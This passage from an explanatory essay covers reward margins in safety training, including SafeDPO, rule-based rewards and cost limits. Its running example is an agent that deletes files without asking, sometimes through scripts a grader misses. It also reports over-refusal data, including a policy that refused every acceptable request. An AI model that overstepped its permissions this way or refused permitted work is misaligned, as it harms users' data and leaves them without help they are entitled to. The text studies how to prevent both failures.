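A second version sets a maximum length and avoids this problem. Wrong answers earn 0, and correct answers earn

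0.5 + 0.0003 × (maximum length − actual length), limited to between 0 and 1.

A correct answer never scores lower than a wrong one, and it still scores higher when it exceeds the maximum length by up to 1,667 tokens. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) and *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describe other reasoning models trained with these length rewards, using a few fixed targets instead of a continuous range.

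A developer who combines a tie-breaker with clustering should add the tie-breaker after clustering. Suppose the disk-space agent gets a bonus of 0.05 for asking first. If the developer adds the bonus to the raw scores, the algorithm may still merge the two behaviors and erase it. A bonus added after clustering is kept, and as long as it is below 1, it can't lift an output above those in a higher cluster.

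### Merging behaviors that are not equal

Treating a small learned gap as a tie is safe when the true gap Δ is also small. When Δ is large, merging the scores can remove the only part of the reward that favored the better behavior. The clustering algorithm uses only the learned scores, so it can't distinguish these cases. Its threshold is also written Δ but is unrelated to the true gap. The threshold of 10 for Skywork V1 is large, since a margin of that size, read as log odds, implies that nearly all judges would prefer the higher-scoring response.

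For the disk-space agent, the harm depends on the reference policy. Suppose the margin is centered on 0.10 with reward noise of 0.15, and the KL penalty is β = 0.05. The table shows how often the fully trained agent asks before deleting files.

| Reference policy | Merged rewards | Original rewards, average over retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Asks 20% of the time | 20% | 57% |
| Asks 50% of the time | 50% | 72% |
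| Asks 90% of the time | 90% | 89% |

If the reference policy already asks before deleting files 90% of the time, treating the small reward gap as a tie does no harm on average and protects the agent from an unlucky retraining. If the reference policy asks only 20% of the time, treating the gap as a tie makes the agent just as consistent, but it consistently deletes files without asking. The original gap was unreliable, but it favored asking in three out of four retrainings.

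Developers should therefore merge outputs only when they have evidence from outside the reward model that the outputs are equally good, such as a list of correct answers or explicit ties from judges who knew the consequences. They can also run the clustering algorithm on their safety-critical pairs before training and count how often it puts a desired and an undesired behavior in the same cluster. The two behaviors in each of those pairs need to keep separate rewards, even if the algorithm merges everything else.

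## Enforcing margins on safety-critical choices

A developer who assigns one reward for asking before deleting files and another for deleting them without asking still has to decide how far apart the two rewards should be. In the disk-space example, the judges' votes set the margin at 0.10. The developer could instead decide how rare deleting without asking has to be and calculate the margin from that.

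### How large the margin has to be

Let A be asking first, B deleting at once, and δ the largest share of B that the developer will accept. Under the exact KL-penalized solution, training adds m/β to the log odds of A over B, so the share of B stays at or below δ if

ln[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + m/β ≥ ln[(1 − δ)/δ].

Solving for the margin gives

m ≥ β × (ln[π_ref(B)/π_ref(A)] + ln[(1 − δ)/δ]).

With β = 0.05, limiting deletions to one in a thousand requires a reward margin of 0.35 if the reference policy deletes at once half the time, and 0.46 if it does so 90% of the time.

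This formula treats the margin as fixed, but retraining the reward model changes it. If retrained margins are normally distributed, the order reverses at most once in a thousand retrainings when

m ≥ 3.1σ.

With the earlier reward noise of 0.15, this also comes to 0.46. But it protects only against a change in the margin's sign. If margins are centered on 0.46 and the reference odds are even, about one retraining in five will produce a margin below 0.35, and the agent will delete immediately more than 0.1% of the time. To keep the agent within the limit in 999 of 1,000 retrainings, the developer has to add the two requirements.

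| Requirement | Reference policy deletes at once 50% of the time | Reference policy deletes at once 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| B at most 1% of the time | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| B at most 0.1% of the time | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| B at most once in a million | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| B at most 0.1% of the time, in 999 of 1,000 retrainings | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Making the mistake ten times rarer adds only 2.3β, or about 0.12, to the required margin. The smallest probabilities are optimistic, though, because real training only approximates the exact solution. If the algorithm divides rewards by each group's standard deviation, the formula has to use the margin after division, which varies from group to group.

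A margin of 0.81 isn't extreme, since a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn it if 69% of judges chose asking first. The developer can also lower the requirement, for example by first training the reference policy on examples of asking. If that policy already asks 90% of the time, the 0.35 in the second row falls to 0.24.

With best-of-n, a larger margin only protects against reversals. It doesn't help if all n samples delete without asking, because there is no better sample to select. Keeping the chance of this below 0.1% takes 10 samples when the sampled model asks half the time, and 66 when it asks 10% of the time.

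### Tying the margin to the behavior

The margin loss described earlier can't guarantee these margins when judges are split, because the sign of the margin still follows the majority. The developer can instead attach the margin to the behavior itself.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive such a rule by subtracting a fixed penalty, C, from the reward of every output labeled unsafe. For the disk-space pair, a vote for asking then contributes −log logistic(m − C) to the loss, and a vote for deleting contributes −log logistic(C − m). If a share p of judges choose asking, training settles at

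m = ln[p/(1 − p)] + C.

When asking gets 52.5% of the votes and C = 0.71, the margin is 0.81. If asking gets only 47.5% from a new sample of judges, the margin is still 0.61, about four times the reward noise.

A penalty that has to work for every unsafe output, including those nobody has measured, must be much larger. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, prove that the share of unsafe outputs stays below δ if

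C ≥ (highest reward − lowest reward) + β ln[(1 − s)/s] + β ln[(1 − δ)/δ],

where s is the smallest share of safe outputs that the reference policy produces on any prompt. The first term covers the worst case, in which the unsafe output has the highest possible reward and the safe one the lowest. If rewards range from −5 to 5 and s is 10%, C has to be about 10.5, of which 10 comes from the range of rewards. If the developer has measured the margin of one pair at 0.10, a penalty of 0.25 is enough to reach 0.35. An audit of specific choices therefore allows a much gentler intervention.

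In practice, too large a penalty can make a model less safe. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters, with the penalty C set to values from 5 to 50. Small values barely reduced unsafe answers, and 30 gave the best balance of safety and helpfulness. At 40 and above, the model avoided risky-looking answers more often but became less safe and less helpful.

### Rules with a hinge loss

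*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used written rules to enforce a margin. A language model grades each answer on yes-or-no questions, such as whether it refuses, complies or criticizes the user, and the rules rank the possible combinations of grades. When a user asks for malware, for example, a short, polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above an answer that contains malware.

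The total reward adds these grades to the score from an ordinary reward model:

total reward = reward model's score + sum of (weight × probability that the statement is true).

To choose the weights, the team minimized a hinge loss over pairs of answers that the rules rank differently:

loss = max(0, 1 − [total reward of the better answer − total reward of the worse answer]).

Once a pair's margin reaches the target of 1, its loss is zero and it no longer affects the weights. The original reward model stays fixed, so the fit can't reach the target by enlarging every reward, as ordinary margin training can. However, larger weights magnify the grader's mistakes.

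The original reward model had learned only from comparisons of helpfulness. On requests that the policy should refuse, it didn't separate good refusals, bad refusals and answers with the forbidden content. Adding the rules put these three kinds of response in the right order. The researchers could check this on held-out examples before training a policy, and refitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop. They needed 518 hand-labeled answers to tune the grader's instructions.

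In a human evaluation with 353 prompts, the researchers compared policies trained with three different rewards.

| Reward | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 0% | 15.3% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 2.7% | 3.0% |

The rules gave the best balance, but the policy trained on human safety comparisons was the only one with no unsafe answers. A developer who cares far more about unsafe answers than about refusals might reasonably choose that policy.

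### Margins from a model's internal representations

Rules take work to write, so Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LEGEND*, estimate safety margins from the internal activity of a language model:

1. Collect harmful questions and pair a harmful answer to each with a standard refusal.
2. Run both answers through a language model and record its internal representation, a long list of numbers, at the last token.
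3. Average the differences between the two representations. The result is a direction that roughly separates refusals from harmful answers.
4. For each pair in a preference dataset, measure how far apart the two answers lie along this direction.
5. Sort the pairs into ten equal groups by this distance and give them required margins from 0.1 to 1.

Training with these margins raised the accuracy of four reward models by an average of 2.1 percentage points on one safety dataset and 2.3 on another. Margins from an ensemble of three reward models worked about equally well but took 72 to 276 minutes to calculate, instead of about 22.

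Feng and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 256 answers to each of 100 questions. They report that win rates improved by about 10%, with gains of 7% to 14% for two of the reward models when choosing among 128 or 256 answers. With only 100 questions, chance could account for much of the improvement. When choosing among 32 or 64 answers, the new reward models sometimes picked harmless but irrelevant answers.

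LEGEND doesn't guarantee a margin for any particular choice. Its groups contain equal numbers of pairs, so a tenth of the dataset always gets the largest required margin, whether those pairs concern weapons or mild rudeness. The direction comes from refusals of harmful questions, so an agent that deletes files without asking may not differ from a careful one along that direction. The choice of language model also matters, since two of the four reward models did worse with margins from a larger model than with no margins.

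### Relabeling with an offset

Kim and colleagues' method, SafeDPO, uses comparisons of helpfulness in which each answer also has a label of safe or unsafe. It changes the data before training:

1. If the more helpful answer is safe, keep the pair as it is.
2. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them so that the safe answer wins.
3. If both answers are unsafe, drop the pair.

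It then trains the policy with DPO and adds an offset, m₀, to pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer. After the swap, the safe answer is preferred in all of these pairs, so the ideal margin is infinite with or without an offset. The offset affects only how strongly training keeps increasing the margin. At a margin of 3, the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.05, and an offset of 10 raises this to 0.999.

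With an offset of 10, a 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 97.2% of test prompts. Safety was already high with no offset and stayed high up to 20, but an offset of 50 made the model less helpful. Kim and colleagues also added the offset to ordinary DPO. The table shows the share of safe answers.

| Training data for ordinary DPO | No offset | Offset of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 38.6% | 51.6% |
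| Helpfulness comparisons, without pairs where the unsafe answer won | 50.5% | 62.1% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 76.8% | 93.9% |

An offset can't make up for labels that reward unsafe answers. It helped most when the labels already favored the safer answer. In that case the model's helpfulness score also rose, from 1.0 to 3.4, on a scale where the starting model scores 0 and the model trained on helpfulness scores 10.

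Newer methods adjust how hard training pushes pairs toward the required margin. In SafeDPO, the push levels off for pairs far below the margin, whereas in Nguyen and colleagues' version it keeps growing. They report better safety and helpfulness than SafeDPO on two small models, but only with mild amplification; stronger settings made both collapse. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives each category of harm its own adaptive margin, because a model trained with one uniform safety score can look safe on average and still be relatively unsafe in a few categories.

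### A cost limit instead of a margin

A large enough helpfulness reward can outweigh a fixed bonus or penalty. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the policy then maximizes reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. A multiplier, λ, sets how heavily cost counts against reward, and it increases whenever the average cost exceeds the limit.

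A limit on average cost creates its own near-tie. Suppose asking first has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1, deleting at once has a reward of 2.2 and a cost of 9, and the limit is zero. The policy can delete at once 10% of the time and still meet the limit, since 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0. Training will therefore adjust λ until the agent deletes at once 10% of the time. With β = 0.05 and even reference odds, the margin between the two combined scores is then only 0.11. If λ stopped at 0.20 instead of the required 0.23, the agent would delete at once 98% of the time.

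The stricter alternative is to forbid every output whose cost exceeds the limit, however helpful it is. The near-tie is then between the cost of deletion and the limit. If the cost model places deletion 0.10 above the limit, with a noise of 0.15, about a quarter of retrained cost models will place it below. With those models, nothing counts against deletion, so its large advantage in helpfulness takes the agent from never deleting without permission to almost always doing so.

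A limit therefore needs a margin too. To catch deletion in 999 of 1,000 retrainings, the developer would have to lower the limit by 0.36, which would also forbid harmless actions with costs between the new and old limits. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), which uses a cost threshold to select training pairs, instead tolerates costs slightly above the threshold so that it excludes fewer answers when none of the available ones falls below it.

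### The case for enforcing margins

Comparisons don't reliably reflect the stakes of a choice, so the stakes have to be added to the reward another way, and requiring a margin is a simple way to do it. When the true gap is 10, raising the disk-space margin from 0.10 to 0.46 cuts the expected loss due to reversals from 2.5 to 0.01.

Extra caution can take very little time compared with the work it protects. If asking takes the user 10 seconds and a wrongful deletion destroys 10 hours of work, asking is worthwhile whenever more than one deletion in 3,600 would be wrongful. The developer doesn't need to know the exact rate to see that asking should get a much higher reward than deleting without asking.

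The first policy that Mu and colleagues at OpenAI trained on human safety comparisons refused every acceptable request in their test set. The reward model had scored refusals of acceptable requests almost as high as helpful answers, which left little margin to discourage refusing. Only a third of the acceptable requests in its training data came with a badly rated refusal, and the data as a whole contained three times as many good examples of refusing as bad ones. The safety comparisons made up 1% of the reward model's training data. The team added a low-rated refusal to every acceptable request, and the next policy no longer refused everything.

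Training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests, and this habit probably spread to acceptable requests because answering them earned barely more reward than refusing. The near-tie alone doesn't fully explain the failure, since equal rewards would have left refusals about as common as under the reference policy. A guaranteed margin in favor of answering acceptable requests would have counteracted the spread.

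A required margin also gives audits of critical choices a clear pass mark. Without one, developers who audit a choice and find a margin of 0.10 have to argue about whether that is enough.

### When the labels are wrong

A required margin makes whichever behavior the developer labels safe much more likely, even when the label is wrong. Suppose a developer accidentally labels asking first as unsafe, so the penalty of 0.71 lowers its margin from 0.10 to −0.61. With β = 0.05 and even reference odds, the agent then asks first about five times in a million, compared with 88% of the time without the penalty. Retraining wouldn't reveal the error, because the margin now favors the wrong behavior by four times the noise.

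Mistakes in preference labels can be hard to notice. Mu and colleagues found that when users were at risk of self-harm, some annotators preferred answers that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. *CompassDPO* (2026) warns that safety training with DPO is sensitive to unreliable comparisons and proposes using the policy's implicit margins to regulate training.

Automatic labels add their own errors. In the OpenAI study, human and automatic labels agreed on 85% of the requests that the automatic system labeled acceptable and 90% of those it labeled as requiring a firm refusal. The largest grading model judged individual statements correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the smallest.

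Random errors matter less than systematic ones. If 10% of the safety labels on a type of choice are wrong at random, ordinary Bradley-Terry training still settles at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2, in the right direction. To catch systematic errors, people have to check the labels, which is feasible if the list of critical choices is short.

Keeping the penalty close to the required size also lets judges' preferences outweigh a mistaken penalty. If the developer wrongly penalizes a behavior by 0.71 but 95% of judges prefer it, it still has a margin of 2.2 after the penalty. A penalty of 10 would overrule the judges. *Suan* (2026) notes that IPO, a variant of DPO, keeps margins from growing without bound, which serves the same purpose.

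### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Margins in favor of refusing can make a model refuse too much. Kim and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The safe ones include questions about how to kill someone in a video game.

| Method | Needless refusals | Safe answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
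| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute this to SafeDPO's strict exclusion of unsafe answers. They didn't run the test without the offset, so the relabeling may have caused some or all of the difference.

The OpenAI study gives a better idea of the downside of a larger margin. When hand-set weights on the rules were all multiplied by ten, unsafe answers fell from 3.8% to 1.4% and needless refusals rose from 9.7% to 12.3%, though the increase in refusals is small enough to be noise. (These figures assume that two column headings in the paper's appendix are swapped, which its text implies.) The weights fitted with the hinge loss led to 5.5% unsafe answers and 6.3% needless refusals.

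Developers can reduce needless refusals by also enforcing margins that favor helpful answers over refusals when a request is acceptable. Mu and colleagues' rules include this ranking. When they added the rules to a reward model that had made a policy overcautious, needless refusals fell from 24.7% to 8.3%, while unsafe answers rose from 0.7% to 3.8%. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) also uses separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. On harmless prompts, the reward depends on the lowest of several scores, including safety and usefulness, so a model can't earn a high reward with a safe but useless answer.

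Enforcing margins for both refusing and answering still can't remove every near-tie. If the reward favors refusing one request and answering a similar one, the margin will often be close to zero for some request in between. The developer can only try to place the boundary between refusing and answering where a mistake in either direction does little harm.

Enforcing a margin is easier when the agent has a third option that inconveniences the user little, such as asking first. An agent that asks before deleting files can still do the job, whereas one that refuses cannot. But asking before emptying its own temporary folder wastes time, and users who see too many such questions may start approving them without reading. The margin for asking should therefore apply only to files that the user might want back.

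### New inputs

A wide margin on the training pairs may not carry over to the situations a deployed agent meets. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, report that safety training with DPO overfits severely. They attribute this to models learning the preferred and rejected answers in a pair unequally well, and adjust the strength of training on each to compensate. A larger offset could worsen overfitting by continuing to widen the margin on pairs the model already orders correctly.

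Scores from the training reward can hide the problem. When Kim and colleagues graded policies with models very similar to those used to train Safe RLHF, Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.3. With independent graders, Safe RLHF did not have a comparable advantage. A developer who checks a margin with the same reward model used to enforce it could be misled in the same way.

Applying the rule during reinforcement learning helps because the grader scores whatever the policy produces, though the protection then depends on the grader. Mu and colleagues point out that their rules penalize a needless refusal as soon as the policy samples one, even if no training comparison resembles it.

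A few missed cases can break the guarantee. Suppose the reference policy asks first 50% of the time, and 1% of its outputs are deletions that the grader fails to recognize, perhaps because the agent deletes the files through a script. The penalty of 0.71 nearly eliminates the deletions that the grader recognizes. The unrecognized deletions keep their original margin of 0.10, and after training they make up 0.27% of outputs, almost three times the limit of 0.1%. If the reward model had originally favored deletion by 0.10, these deletions would make up 13%.

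The developer therefore has to test the finished policy on new prompts and count actual deletions, however the agent carries them out. A policy at the 0.1% limit would still delete files without permission about 1,000 times in a million requests, so software that blocks irreversible commands until the user confirms is a useful second barrier.

### Who decides what is critical

Every method here depends on someone's list of unacceptable behaviors. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already agreed on one and do not study how to design it. In Kim and colleagues' evaluation, GPT-4 gave each answer a single harmlessness score based on fourteen considerations, ranging from terrorism and child abuse to the handling of political controversies. Many people would include the first two in a list of critical choices but object to including the third.

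Leaving the margin to the votes means that annotators decide it, perhaps without knowing that they are doing so. A written list at least allows other people to object to an entry, and it can also reflect the system's purpose. Pukdee and colleagues note that the comparisons that matter most for safety are between harmful and acceptable answers, while for reasoning they are between correct solutions and plausible near-misses.

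Every entry on the list needs checked labels, test prompts and a tolerable rate of false alarms, and an agent with hundreds of entries may end up asking about everything. There will still be pressure to add more, because each addition looks prudent on its own. The best candidates are safety-critical choices where the safer behavior has little downside, such as asking before deleting files.

In some safety-critical choices, every option does harm if it is wrong. If someone describes symptoms that might be an emergency, sending them to hospital needlessly wastes time and money, and reassuring them wrongly could be fatal. The right answer depends on the symptoms, so a fixed margin in favor of either answer would be wrong for some patients. The developer has to make the reward depend more accurately on the medical facts before deciding how strongly it should favor one answer.
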